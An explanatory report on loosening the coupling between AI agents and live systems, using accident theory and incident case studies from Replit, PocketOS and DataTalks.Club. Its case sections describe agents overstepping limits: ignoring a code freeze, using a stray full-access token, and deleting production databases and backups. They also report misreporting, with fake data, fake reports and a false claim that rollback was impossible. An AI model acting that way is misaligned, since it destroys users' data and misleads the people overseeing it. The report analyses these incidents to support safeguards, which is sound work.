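# Tight coupling between deployed AI agents and live infrastructure, and how to loosen it

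## What tight coupling is, and how it can be loosened

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as computer commands or calls to an online service, and chooses its next step based on the results. Companies now let agents change databases, cloud servers and program code. Agents do some of this work on copies and drafts, where a mistake does little harm, and some on live systems (which engineers call "production") that real users and real data depend on. An agent and a live system are tightly coupled when the agent's action takes effect there at once, with little slack and hardly any chance for a person to step in. The term comes from research on industrial accidents, where the sociologist Charles Perrow used it to explain the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania.

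Even a small effect can be permanent. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an AI assistant that altered an Australian gym-booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period. It also removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not approved this, and the assistant could not reverse it. AI developer Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* says such accidents happen because agents work with less human oversight and so have more room to misread what a user wants.

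### From the model's output to the live effect

A language model only produces output; other software has to act on it. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers, describes the process. Suppose an online shop asks an agent to clear duplicate customer records out of its database. The developers have given the model a list of tools, each with a name and a description of the inputs it takes. The model replies with a structured request that contains the name of a tool, such as one that runs database commands, and the text of the command. The database doesn't change until the developers' own program runs that command. The program then sends the output back to the model, and the process repeats until the model stops requesting tools.

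To reach the database, that program presents a credential (a key, token or role), which the database checks. The database can check whether the credential permits an action, but not whether anyone wanted it done. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six cyber security agencies from five countries wrote together, gives a hypothetical example. A company gives a maintenance agent broad write access to its file systems. A malicious insider asks the agent to install a security patch on every machine and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it to.

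The natural place for a check is after the model makes a request and before the program runs it. Developers can't do this for some tools. Anthropic runs web search and one form of code execution on its own servers, and the operation has usually finished by the time the developer's program receives the request. A check also has to examine the contents of a request as well as the tool name. One of the standard tools runs shell commands, which can be almost anything the operating system accepts, so a request to list a folder and a request to wipe a disk arrive under the same tool name.

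### Perrow's theory and the reply to it

Perrow's encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* (2001) describes a tightly coupled system as one in which processing cannot wait, the steps come in one fixed order, only one method reaches the goal, and there is little slack in supplies, equipment and staff. The only buffers are those that designers built in. In a loosely coupled system, people can delay steps, reorder them, or find substitutes on the spot.

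His other dimension is complexity of interaction. In a complex system the parts sit close together, share connections and feed back into one another, and operators have to infer the system's state from indirect signs. A system can be high on one dimension and low on the other. A dam is simple but tightly coupled, because people can understand a failure but can't contain it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because a substitute can take the class and a dean can retract a bad decision.

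Three Mile Island was both complex and tightly coupled. Four things failed there. Three had failed before, and the fourth was a newly installed safety device. Operators could have easily handled any one of these failures alone, but together they produced readings that were correct but misleading. The operators followed their training, and over half the core melted. Perrow called such an event a "normal accident", meaning one that is rare but inherent in the system. In a complex system, small failures can combine in ways no designer foresaw, and if the system is also tightly coupled, the effects can cascade before anyone understands them.

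In *Getting to Catastrophe*, Perrow (2012) reserved the term "normal accident" for cases in which everyone had tried hard to be safe, and blamed Chernobyl, Bhopal and Fukushima on bad management. By that standard, many accidents with AI agents will not be normal accidents either, because they will come from ordinary mistakes, such as issuing a key that grants far too much access. Coupling still determines how far such a mistake spreads and how long people have to catch it (the deletion of the software company PocketOS's live database took seconds).

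A group of researchers at Berkeley thought Perrow was too pessimistic. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) studied flight operations on aircraft carriers in response to the prevailing view that most organisations running hazardous technology under tight coupling and time pressure "will fail spectacularly at some point". The high-reliability school drew on carriers, air traffic control and a few similar cases to conclude that safe organisations share technical expertise, stable processes, a high priority on safety, close attention to small problems, and a habit of learning from them. On this view, safety depends largely on front-line workers who know the technology and may have to depart from a foolish rule.

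Examples did not settle the argument. The political scientist Scott Sagan collected near misses with American nuclear weapons and concluded in Perrow's favour, but Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, point out that the same near misses could show either how lucky the world was or how well the defences held. Their more damaging objection is that both schools misjudged which systems are tightly coupled. They argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately loosened the coupling. The designers divided the sky into sectors that barely interact, restricted handoffs between them, and kept aircraft far enough apart that a controller can correct a mistake before it matters. Perrow grants much of this in his own article, noting that air traffic was more tightly coupled before separation rules and narrow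 lanes became feasible.

The best example of the high-reliability school is therefore a case of loosened coupling. Leveson and colleagues draw a distinction that is directly relevant to AI agents, between the natural process and the system that people build around it. Operators can't postpone the heat in a reactor core. Deleting a customer table can nearly always wait until the next day, and it happens instantly only if someone built the service that way. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, observe that tightly coupled designs often add functionality and efficiency, though simpler, decoupled ones can usually achieve the same basic goals.

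The high-reliability approach probably transfers less well to AI agents. Its proponents described organisations whose members "know almost everything technical about what they are doing". Nobody can claim to know an AI agent that well, because, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn, it may act differently on two identical prompts.

### The separations

A separation is any measure that stands between an agent's action and its effect on a live system. Two separations concern where the agent works. A staging environment is a copy of the live system in which people or agents try changes first. A sandbox is an environment that limits which files, networks and services the agent can reach.

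Credential scope is the set of actions and resources that a key, token or role permits. Narrowing it shrinks the blast radius, the damage a single wrong action can do. The six agencies also want keys that expire when the job is done.

An approval gate holds an action until a person or a program allows it. If the program is a model that judges each proposed action and blocks the dangerous ones, it is called an action classifier. A gate can be a hard limit, which the user cannot override, or a soft warning, which the user can dismiss. The agencies insist that designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions need approval.

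A rate limit caps how many actions, or how much value, may pass in a given time. An automatic stop halts activity without human action once a threshold is crossed.

There are two ways to undo an action. Rollback returns the system to an earlier recorded state. Compensation offsets the action with a new one, as a refund offsets a wrong charge. An action is irreversible if neither can remove its effect. With manual fallback, staff keep the means and skill to run the system by hand while the automation is off.

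### A simple model of the loss

A short formula shows what each measure is for:

expected daily loss = N × p × (1 − g) × k × c × (1 − u)

N is the number of actions agents attempt on the live system each day, and p is the share of them that are harmful. A gate stops a share g of the harmful actions. Each one that gets through repeats k times before someone or something halts it, each repetition costs c, and the company later recovers a share u of the loss.

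The numbers in this example are invented. A company's agent sends 500 actions a day straight to the live system, with no gate, and one in 500 is harmful. A harmful action runs ten times before anyone notices, each run costs $400, and none of the loss is recovered. The expected loss is 500 × 0.002 × 10 × $400, or $4,000 a day. The company then adds six separations, one after another.

| Separation added | Term it changes | Invented change | Expected daily loss |
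|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | $4,000 |
| Staging environment | N | 500 to 200 | $1,600 |
| Sandbox | N | 200 to 100 | $800 |
| Approval gate | g | 0 to 0.6 | $320 |
| Rate limit | k | 10 to 4 | $128 |
| Narrower credential | c | $400 to $100 | $32 |
| Undo | u | 0 to 0.75 | $8 |

The table simplifies slightly, because some measures affect more than one factor. Staging should also lower p, since it exposes some faulty changes on the copy. A narrow credential also lowers N, because the service refuses anything outside the credential's scope, and a sandbox may also lower c. Manual fallback would mostly lower c, by shortening an outage. Because the factors are multiplied, a gate that stops 60% of harmful actions and an undo that recovers 60% of the losses are equally effective on paper, but only the gate makes the agent wait.

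The formula wrongly treats its terms as independent. With all six measures in place, about 29 harmful actions a year get past the gate, and recovery reduces the cost of each from $400 to $100. But if one in a hundred of them uses a key that can delete both the customer data and the backups, that action costs $500,000 and nothing can be recovered. The expected loss then rises from $8 a day to about $408, nearly all of it from an event that happens about once every three and a half years.

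The formula's result is still too low when its averages include the rare case. Entering the true average loss before recovery ($5,396) and the true average share recovered (about 74%) gives only $111 a day. The average of a product equals the product of the averages only when the quantities are uncorrelated, and here the loss is largest when recovery fails.

Engineers call this common-cause failure. One example is the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. The shuttle's booster joints had a primary rubber seal, or O-ring, and a spare. Leveson and colleagues recount that the primary seal's failure led to the spare's failure. Having a spare had also done harm earlier, by convincing managers that the shuttle would survive a cold-weather launch even if the primary seal failed. Good backups can similarly lead a company, without its noticing, to let its agent do things it would otherwise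 not have allowed.

Other terms also depend on each other. For example, g differs between a reviewer who sees five requests a day and one who sees five hundred, because attention declines with routine approvals (approval fatigue). A safeguard can also be a hazard. Dulac and colleagues note that at the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium added for safety broke off and blocked the coolant, causing part of the core to melt.

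The formula also captures coupling fairly well but hardly captures complexity in Perrow's sense. It counts each action separately as harmful or harmless, so it misses harm that comes from a combination, as it did at Three Mile Island. For example, an agent may rename a folder in the morning and run a routine clean-up script in the afternoon. Each action may be harmless on its own, but together they can delete the folder.

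### Two tests

A separation's usefulness depends on its actual values of g, k, c and u when something goes wrong and some time after installation. This raises two questions for every case: did the separation work when someone needed it, and was it still in force after months of use?

Answering the first question requires an incident or experiment in which a harmful action actually tested the separation. A backup that nobody has ever restored from doesn't meet that standard. Incidents are a skewed sample, though, because cases where a gate stops a bad command are rarely reported. Perrow complained in *Accidents, Normal* that investigators find conditions A and B after an accident and blame them, while no one looks at the plants that had A and B and no accident.

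The question about months of use concerns erosion, in which a separation loses its effect through habit, exceptions, workarounds or formal relaxation. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) applies to AI companies a concept from research on the *Challenger* disaster, that people who repeatedly break a safety rule without harm come to see the breach as normal. Pressure to produce speeds this up by shifting the burden of proof onto whoever argues for caution. The shuttle programme shows how common such exceptions can become. According to Dulac and colleagues, it had more than 3,000 waivers at any time, each permitting flight with a potential problem unresolved. By comparison, the programme had a little over 4,000 components whose failure could destroy the vehicle, either alone or if a backup function also failed.

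With agents, a separation can weaken even if its settings don't change. In another scenario from the six agencies, a company reviews a procurement agent's permissions only when it deploys the agent. Other agents gradually come to rely on its outputs, and an attacker who breaks into one minor tool gains the power to change contracts and approve payments. Agents' workloads also change. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an analysis of millions of interactions, found that the company's coding agent, Claude Code, is working on its own for longer. A gate that suited short, closely watched tasks may not suit longer ones.

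## Replit's deleted database: separating development from production

Replit is an online service where people build software by describing what they want to an AI agent, a practice many call "vibe coding". In July 2025 its agent deleted a customer's live database. There was no staging environment between the agent and the database, and the only safeguard was a written instruction to change nothing.

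### The deletion

The customer, Jason Lemkin, runs SaaStr, a community for people in the software business. AI Incident Database's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), a copy of a report by the news site The Register, follows his posts day by day. On 12 July he wrote that he had built a prototype in a few hours. By 17 July he had run up $607.70 in charges on top of his $25 monthly plan, and he called Replit the most addictive app he had used since childhood. A day later he complained that the agent hid bugs behind fake data and fake reports, and he then found that his database was gone.

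Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. This rule was written in `replit.md`, the agent's file of standing instructions, which prohibited any change without explicit permission. *How to Prevent an AI Agent From Dropping Your Production Database* (Tianzhou, 2026) reconstructs what happened next. At 4:26 a.m., some of the agent's database queries came back empty. The agent ran `npm run db:push`, a command that alters a database's tables to match the definitions in the code, and every table disappeared. The tables had held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies.

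Developers often run that command on development databases, where the worst result is losing some test records. Lemkin's app used a single database for both the version he was building and the version with the real records. In *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*, his company, SaaStr, calls this the biggest problem and admits that nobody there had imagined the two versions shared a database.

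Fortune reported that when Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had panicked and destroyed months of work in seconds. But the project was days old, and a language model produces a confession the same way it produces any other text, so the reply is poor evidence of why the agent acted. Tianzhou points out that Lemkin had only a chat transcript to go on, and argues that the database itself should log each command and who sent it.

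The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. He tried one anyway and it worked. (Fortune reports that he recovered the data "manually", which probably means he ran the rollback himself.) Replit's quick-start guide had already listed database changes among the things a rollback reverses, according to The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database*. Tianzhou puts Lemkin's loss at about 100 hours and no revenue, since the app was not yet in commercial use. In the earlier formula, u, the share of the loss that a company recovers, was high, but it would have been zero if Lemkin had believed the agent.

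### Why the freeze failed

According to SaaStr, Lemkin warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. On 20 July, after the recovery, he posted that nobody could enforce a code freeze on a service like Replit, and seconds later the agent broke that day's freeze too.

A model works out its next action from text that includes its instructions, the user's goals, error messages and query results, and any of the others may outweigh an instruction. As Tianzhou puts it, "A rule in a prompt is a request, not a lock." An enforced boundary sits outside the model. If the agent's credential doesn't allow it to drop tables, the database rejects the command, whatever reasoning led to it.

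In the formula, an instruction lowers p, the share of attempted actions that are harmful, but it is most likely to fail when it is needed. The agent had little reason to touch the tables while everything worked. Empty query results, however, look like a fault, and developers train coding models to fix faults.

The boundary also has to check the commands sent to the database. Tianzhou notes that a sandbox around the agent's computer would detect a connection to the database but not the command sent through it. Tianzhou proposes a rule at the database that rejects any command to drop or empty a production table, and any deletion that doesn't specify which rows. Tianzhou's company, Bytebase, sells a tool that does this, though ordinary database permissions can provide much of the same protection.

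Instructions are still useful because permission settings can't express every rule. For example, Lemkin's agent also filled a database with 4,000 fictional people, and a database can check who may add a record but not whether the person in it exists.

### What Replit changed

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion was unacceptable and "should never be possible". Within 72 hours he announced separate databases for development and production, better rollback, and a planning mode in which the agent discusses changes without making them. Replit first offered the separate databases in beta, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*. Replit also gave the agent access to the company's documentation, according to its *August 1, 2025* (2025) release notes. That should make false claims about rollback rarer, but it only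 gives the model better information. SaaStr welcomed the planning mode but doubted it amounted to a real freeze.

Replit still separates development and production databases in late 2026. Its user guide, *Development and production*, states that the agent cannot modify the production database. An app's code finds its database through a setting called `DATABASE_URL`, which holds the address of the development database in the editor and the agent's sessions, and that of the production database in the published app. The command that wiped out Lemkin's tables would now wipe out only the development tables.

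*The Replit Agent can't remember the database architecture*, a complaint on Replit's user forum, describes a user's months of trying to get the agent to remember that development and production have separate databases, even after documenting the difference in every way available. Written reminders failed, as they had for Lemkin, but this time the data went into the development database. The records were in the wrong place, but the live system was undamaged.

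Full separation took almost eleven months. Copies of certain older apps kept the original's database address, so two apps and their published versions could all use one database. Replit shut these shared databases down on 8 June 2026. Recovery has also improved. Owners can restore a production database to a chosen moment in the past 7 or 28 days, depending on their plan, although Replit's *Data recovery* warns that they must restore the code separately.

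Replit has since expanded the agent's access to let it query the live database in read-only mode, according to Replit's *February 13, 2026* (2026) release notes. The agent reads from a replica, a continuously updated copy that accepts no changes.

The other extension concerns publishing. Releasebot's *Replit Release Notes* (2026), which reproduces the company's announcements, describes a new Monitoring Agent in an entry dated 23 October 2026. The agent investigates faults in a published app, attempts a fix and tests it. By default, a person reviews and publishes the fix, but an owner can switch on an experimental setting called Auto-republish, which publishes fixes automatically. *Monitoring a deployment*, a page in Replit's user guide, also says owners can configure automatic republishing.

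That button matters more than the rule about databases suggests, because the app the agent builds can write to the production database even though the agent can't. A published app has to save its customers' data. Suppose the agent writes a routine that removes duplicate accounts and gets the matching rule wrong. The routine deletes only a few test accounts in development, but it deletes real customers' accounts once the app is published. Only a check before publication can prevent this, and under Auto-republish that check is the agent's test of its own fix.

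### How a staging environment works for an agent

A separate development database keeps the agent away from live data, but it usually holds only test records. To find out how a change would affect the real records, the agent needs a copy of them, and copying a large database in full is slow and takes a lot of storage.

Neon, a database company whose service Replit uses, avoids this problem with copy-on-write. A new copy, or branch, starts as a set of pointers to the same stored pages as the original. When someone changes a page in the branch, the system writes a new version of that page for the branch and leaves the original alone. If an agent branches a 100-gigabyte database and changes 200 megabytes of it, the branch needs roughly 200 megabytes of new storage. Neon also keeps a history of changes, typically for up to seven days, and can create a branch from any moment in that period. Replit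 has used this to show people their app as it was three days earlier, including its data, while the current version keeps running.

A preview deployment is a temporary running copy of the whole app. Replit offers one when an owner publishes an update that changes the database. Replit first compares the structure of the development and production databases, works out which commands would make production match development, and flags any that could remove data. The owner can then open the preview, which runs the new version of the app on a copy of the production data with the changes already made. Replit alters the production database only after the owner approves.

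For the comparison, Replit chose a deterministic tool, drizzle-kit, according to *Building Production-ready Apps with Automated Database Migrations on Replit*, Plushcap's summary of a post by Replit's engineers. The agent decides how the development database is structured, but drizzle-kit derives the commands for the live one, and the same input always produces the same commands. The new version of the app then goes through a security scan, a build and packaging before it replaces the old one. Replit says all this usually takes a minute or two.

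Publishing carries over only changes to the database's structure, not its data. If the agent deletes every row in the development customer table, production is unaffected, but if it deletes a column, the next publication will propose deleting that column for every real customer. The separation therefore prevents the first kind of damage and delays the second until someone can review it, which offers little protection if the owner approves without looking.

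Agents that configure cloud services need another kind of copy, an emulator, which is a program that imitates those services on a developer's own machine. Developers traditionally test such work by deploying it to a real cloud account. LocalStack's *What AWS Summit NYC 2026 Told Us About Agentic AI* lists the drawbacks: the agent needs live credentials, each test run costs money, and the agent must wait while the cloud provider sets things up. The need for live credentials is the serious drawback. At the software company PocketOS, a task that began in staging ended in the live database. LocalStack makes an emulator of AWS, Amazon's cloud business. In November 2026 Amazon released a free one, AWS Emulator, which it is promoting for use by both developers and coding agents (AWS, 2026).

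Agents wrote all of AWS Emulator's code, and no one on the team has written or reviewed any of it. In *How we built the agents that built AWS Emulator*, the Amazon engineer Goldberg (2026) describes his initial method. An agent wrote tests of how AWS services behave and revised them until they passed against the real AWS. It then built a local imitation that passed the same tests. A passable version of one service, a message queue, took 15 minutes, and the rest of AWS took a weekend.

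This keeps the copy consistent with the original only where tests exist. Elsewhere, the emulator can differ from AWS without anyone noticing, and Goldberg says the weekend version obviously had gaps. The emulator also starts without a company's own data, permissions or half-forgotten settings. Of these arrangements, an emulator puts the agent furthest from the live system, because the agent needs no real credential, but it probably gives the least faithful picture of the company's own setup.

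Figures on how much agents use such copies come mainly from Neon, which the data company Databricks owns. Databricks' *State of AI Agents* (2026) reports that agents build 80% of databases and 97% of testing and development environments. Smartbridge's *The State of AI Agents in 2026* explains that these shares describe activity on Neon by October 2025, not company databases in general. Both shares were 0.1% two years earlier. SaaStr's *10 Interesting Learnings from Databricks' State of AI Agents 2026* concludes that human engineers are now largely out of the loop.

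The numbers on who creates branches are weak evidence that agents test their changes before release. Replit's agent set up a Neon database for each app that had to store data, and each checkpoint in the app's history effectively became a branch. A few products like this could produce an enormous number of branches on which nobody tests anything. More useful measures would be the share of production changes that went through a branch or preview first, and how many of those changes were stopped by testing.

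### How a staging copy loses its value

A copy begins to differ from the live system as soon as people change either one, a problem engineers call drift. In the Replit forum thread *Support for moving and updating databases between dev and production*, one user had 84 tables in development and 71 in production. The user had left this gap intentionally and planned to close it with their own program. But Replit's publishing tool also detected the difference, and the user couldn't tell whether clicking "Submit" would create the same tables a second time.

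Some drift on Replit comes from the platform. Its current development databases run on Replit's own machines, while production runs on Neon. Production requires encrypted connections and the development database doesn't support them, so code that requires either setting will fail in one of the two environments. The publishing tool also leaves out several things a developer may have added to a database, including triggers, small programs that run automatically when data changes. An agent could add a trigger that logs every deletion, see it work in development, and then publish the app without it.

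Test data hides other faults. An agent can add a required field to an empty table without trouble, but the same change may fail on a table full of customers who have no value for that field. A rule that no two accounts may share an email address fails if two real accounts already share one. Renaming a column is worse, because it can look like one deletion and one addition. Losing the old column's data wouldn't matter in a development database with ten invented customers, but it could in production. Replit asks the owner to confirm the rename during publishing, and if the owner doesn't, the data in the old column is lost.

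A preview on a copy of the live data should expose most of these problems. It can't reproduce real traffic, so a query that runs quickly for one tester may be too slow when a thousand customers run it at once. Copy-on-write duplicates the database with little extra storage, but a preview also needs servers to run the app and a person with time to test it.

Realistic development data can compromise privacy, because a faithful copy of production contains other people's information. When Replit introduced the sharing of agent chats in October 2026, it warned that the shared development links open live servers, not isolated read-only previews. A developer who had copied customer records into development could expose them to colleagues through these links. Companies can replace names and addresses with invented ones, but this may also remove the unusual values that would have broken the update.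 The agent's read-only access to production reduces the need for copies, since it can look up real values directly, but it also exposes customer data to the model.

The pressure to skip staging is strongest when the live data itself is wrong. In *Go back to unified Database*, a Replit user, ericgurr, asked how to return to a single shared database because the agent could correct errors only in the development copy. The agent had recommended removing the development database, which struck him as dangerous. Another user agreed that he shouldn't remove it, and he decided to make the corrections himself through the database console. The agent still couldn't correct production data, but the fixes went straight into production without a trial run, and nothing stops a person in that position from pasting in commands that the agent wrote.

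His complaint was fair, because publishing carries over changes to the database's structure but not corrections to its data. Another user, who had worked with databases since 1989, wanted to turn a column of free text into a fixed set of categories. Each existing value had to be converted at the same moment as the code changed, and the user could find no way to do it. Replit's help page *Database* recommends adding a migration command that runs at each deployment, or running one by hand from a shell in the production environment. Both are normal engineering practice, but they let custom commands reach live data, probably without the warnings that the publishing tool gives about its own changes.

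Lemkin still builds on Replit. In 2026 SaaStr had an agent there handle the marketing for its annual event, and credited it with selling more tickets than a person had the year before. But the company keeps what it values most out of the agent's reach instead of relying on staging to protect it. In *The brutal truth about "vibe coding" your way to production*, SaaStr explains that it designed its new sites so that the agent has no access to its archive of more than ten years of articles.

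## PocketOS: a credential that reached from staging into production

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. An AI agent deleted the company's production database on 24 April 2026, according to AI Incident Database's *Railway API*. Unlike Lemkin's app, PocketOS had a staging environment. The agent was working there, but it found a token that also worked in production.

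### The deletion

The company's founder, Jer Crane, gave the fullest account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which he posted on X the next day. PocketOS was using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, which Crane calls Anthropic's flagship model. During a routine task in staging, the agent hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume (the disk on which a database keeps its data) at PocketOS's hosting provider, Railway.

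The agent needed a Railway token for that, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove custom web domains, but it had the account's full permissions. The agent used it to send a one-line delete request for the volume through Railway's API, which lets programs give Railway commands. Railway did not ask for confirmation. The deletion took nine seconds and removed the production database and its volume-level backups.

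The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Like the Replit agent's confession, this is poor evidence of why it acted, and Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* discusses it under the heading "Confessing without understanding". But the guess is consistent with the deletion request, which identified the volume by a long ID and didn't mention an environment, so Railway couldn't tell that the agent had the wrong one in mind.

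### What PocketOS recovered

The newest backup that PocketOS could restore by itself was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, firms had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping those firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Firms that had signed up in the previous three months no longer had accounts, although the payment service was still billing them. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover anything.

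On 27 April Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, "apparently in full" according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Little or no data was therefore permanently lost. The deletion still caused an outage, which Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* puts at 30 hours, and a weekend of emergency work. PocketOS presumably also had to merge the recovered database with whatever its customers had entered into the old copy in the meantime.

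Railway's response, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that the company keeps "disaster backups" at another site for all its customers, whether or not they have set up their own. Crane had quoted Railway's documentation, which warned that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, but Abdelwahab writes that the deletion spread to the volume-level backups and made them look unavailable in the dashboard, Railway's control page. The difference hardly mattered to PocketOS that weekend, since only Railway's staff could get the data back.

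### What could have stopped it, and who was to blame

A more cautious model would have asked before deleting anything. Crane stresses that he was paying for the best model and had given it explicit safety rules. But the rule the agent quoted afterwards prohibited destructive commands in git, a tool that tracks versions of code. It didn't cover deleting a disk through a web request. Better wording might have helped, but the agent could still have disregarded it.

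Cursor could have held the command for approval. According to documentation Crane quotes, it has guardrails that can stop commands that would destroy a production environment. The agent used `curl`, a common command for sending web requests, so Cursor would have had to detect the deletion in the request or ask for approval every time the agent used `curl`. Crane doesn't mention whether PocketOS had allowed Cursor to run commands without approval. He cites a December 2025 case in which an agent ran more commands after a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". A Cursor employee acknowledged a critical bug in the mode that should have prevented this.

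Railway could have delayed the deletion. It already gave people who deleted a volume through its dashboard 48 hours to change their minds, but API requests took effect immediately. Railway's staff knew this. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a customer reported deleting the wrong production volume on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS incident. An employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, as the documentation noted. When Crane raised the alarm, Railway's chief executive answered that such a deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible" and that the company had tests for it. The tests probably covered Railway's own agent, which has to submit destructive changes for review. An outside agent with a token could call the API directly, without that review.

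Crane blames Cursor, Railway and the backup design, and leaves the model's share of the blame for another post. Railway accepts some responsibility. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, but admits that the token-creation page didn't make the right choice obvious. Some developers blamed PocketOS. In *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a Railway forum thread started by sungkhum, one user wrote that people would be fine as long as they didn't leave a production key in a random file. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

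Railway seems to bear the most responsibility because it had the easiest remedy. The delay already existed in one part of its product, and the company extended it to the API within days. PocketOS had left a powerful token where an agent could read it and had no recent backup elsewhere. Crane says, believably, that he would never have stored the token if he had known what it could do, but an independent backup would have protected him even without that knowledge. The model made the actual mistake, but a hosting provider with many customers who use agents has to expect that some agent will eventually make a similar one.

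### Two similar reports

Two months earlier, a Claude Code agent had deleted the live systems of DataTalks.Club, an online course platform. Fortune (2026) traces the deletion to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. Alexey Grigorev, the engineer responsible, describes it in detail in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, written under the name alexeyondata.

Grigorev managed the platform with Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud resources and tracks the ones it manages in a state file. On 26 February 2026 he began adding a second website to the same setup, to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Claude advised him to keep the two separate, but he overruled it. He had left the state file on his old computer, so Terraform had no record of the existing resources and began creating duplicates.

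Grigorev stopped it and told the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied over the old Terraform folder for comparison. The agent unpacked it, which replaced the current state file with the old one, and then proposed `terraform destroy` as a cleaner way to finish. That command removes everything in the state file, which now listed the real platform. Grigorev thought this sounded logical and let the agent run the command.

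The automated snapshots disappeared too. He upgraded his support plan, which added about 10% to his bill, and Amazon's staff found a snapshot that he couldn't see in his console. They restored it 24 hours after the deletion, including 1,943,200 rows in one table of course answers.

Grigorev had given his agent access to production and watched it work, whereas the PocketOS agent got access that nobody had meant it to have. But in both cases the agent was trying to fix a smaller problem, had a credential that worked on the live system, and deleted the data and the backups that the customer could see with one command. Both companies recovered because the provider held a copy that couldn't be deleted with the customer's credentials.

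The other report is much weaker. In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished edit of the second season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality series. Gil (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show*, notes that the claim came from unnamed sources, who said the production company Mastiff had given the agent access to its server. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* repeated the story but added that the broadcaster, TV4, blamed "the human factor". Four days later Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, reported that TV4's investigation had found human error, a failed backup and no AI involvement. The raw footage survived, but the launch was postponed from November to 2027.

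On this evidence, the series doesn't belong on a list of AI incidents. Like the Railway customer's mistake on 13 April, it shows that people also delete the wrong thing, and that the damage then depends on the backups.

### Narrowing a credential

An API token works for whoever presents it, so Railway treated the agent's request like one from a deployment script with the same kind of token. Giving each agent its own identity and credentials partly fixes this. The provider's logs then show which actions came from the agent, and staff can revoke its access without locking out a colleague.

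Railway's *Public API*, a page of its documentation, lists a token that works in only one environment, although Crane wrote that nobody could restrict Railway's tokens this way. The last column below covers whether each type of token would have let the agent delete PocketOS's production volume.

| Type of token | What it reaches | Could it have deleted the volume? |
|---|---|---|
| Account (the type the agent found) | Everything the user can reach, in all workspaces | Yes |
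| Workspace | All resources in one workspace | Yes, if issued for the workspace holding the volume |
| Project, for production | One environment in one project | Probably |
| Project, for staging | One environment in one project | No |
| OAuth (for outside apps) | Whatever the user approved | Depends on the approval |

The production row shows the limits of dividing access by environment. PocketOS used the token to manage its services' web domains, and the domains its customers used presumably belonged to production. A token that manages those domains would need access to production, and could then probably delete the database too. To prevent this, the token must also be limited by action, so that it can only change domains. Crane was right that Railway lacked this, and the documentation still lists no such option for the tokens that users create in the dashboard. Some companies do offer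 limits by action, such as Twilio (2025), a communications service, which added one role that can create and delete API keys and another that can only view them.

Giving the agent a narrow token wouldn't have protected PocketOS, because the agent used a different one. An agent's real scope is the union of the scopes of all the keys it can read. A developer may issue a staging key and a read-only key for production logs, but one forgotten account token in the same folder makes both restrictions pointless. Someone therefore has to check every file and setting the agent can open, as well as the key it was given.

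Read-only access is a sensible default, since an agent can investigate most faults without changing anything, and a person can grant write access for a particular job. Some services don't offer read-only access. Datta (2026) explains in *Railway's security incident* that a password for Prisma Postgres, a hosted database, always gives read and write access to the whole database.

Read access alone can also do harm, because stored records often contain other keys. *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on Railway in October 2026. The attacker stole a credential that Railway had intended only for building customers' apps. What a credential can do depends on which systems accept it, whatever its creator intended, and an internal scheduling system accepted this one. That let the attacker read the records of other builds, including some customers' passwords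 and keys. The build records also held tokens for customers' code, but each was read-only and covered a single repository. The attacker eventually decrypted stored secrets from up to 1.85% of workspaces, or about 100,000.

Short-lived tokens limit how long a forgotten token stays dangerous. If PocketOS's domain token had expired after an hour, it would probably have been useless when the agent found it. Railway now offers AI tools a connection that works this way, called an MCP server. The user logs in through a browser, chooses which projects the tool may reach, and never stores a token on disk. Abdelwahab adds that the connection offers only predefined tools, "so it's not possible for an agent to go rogue". That overstates the protection, because an agent can misuse a predefined tool, and an old token on the same computer would still let it bypass the connection.

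### Slower deletion and separate backups

Since the incident, Railway has treated any deletion through its API as a "soft delete". It marks the volume as deleted but keeps the data for 48 hours, during which the customer can undo the deletion. It also delays deleting backups. Crane had demanded a confirmation that an agent can't complete on its own, such as a text message to the owner. That would have broken automated scripts that rely on Railway to carry out commands immediately. Delaying the actual deletion doesn't make the script or the agent wait, so people in a hurry have little reason to switch the delay off.

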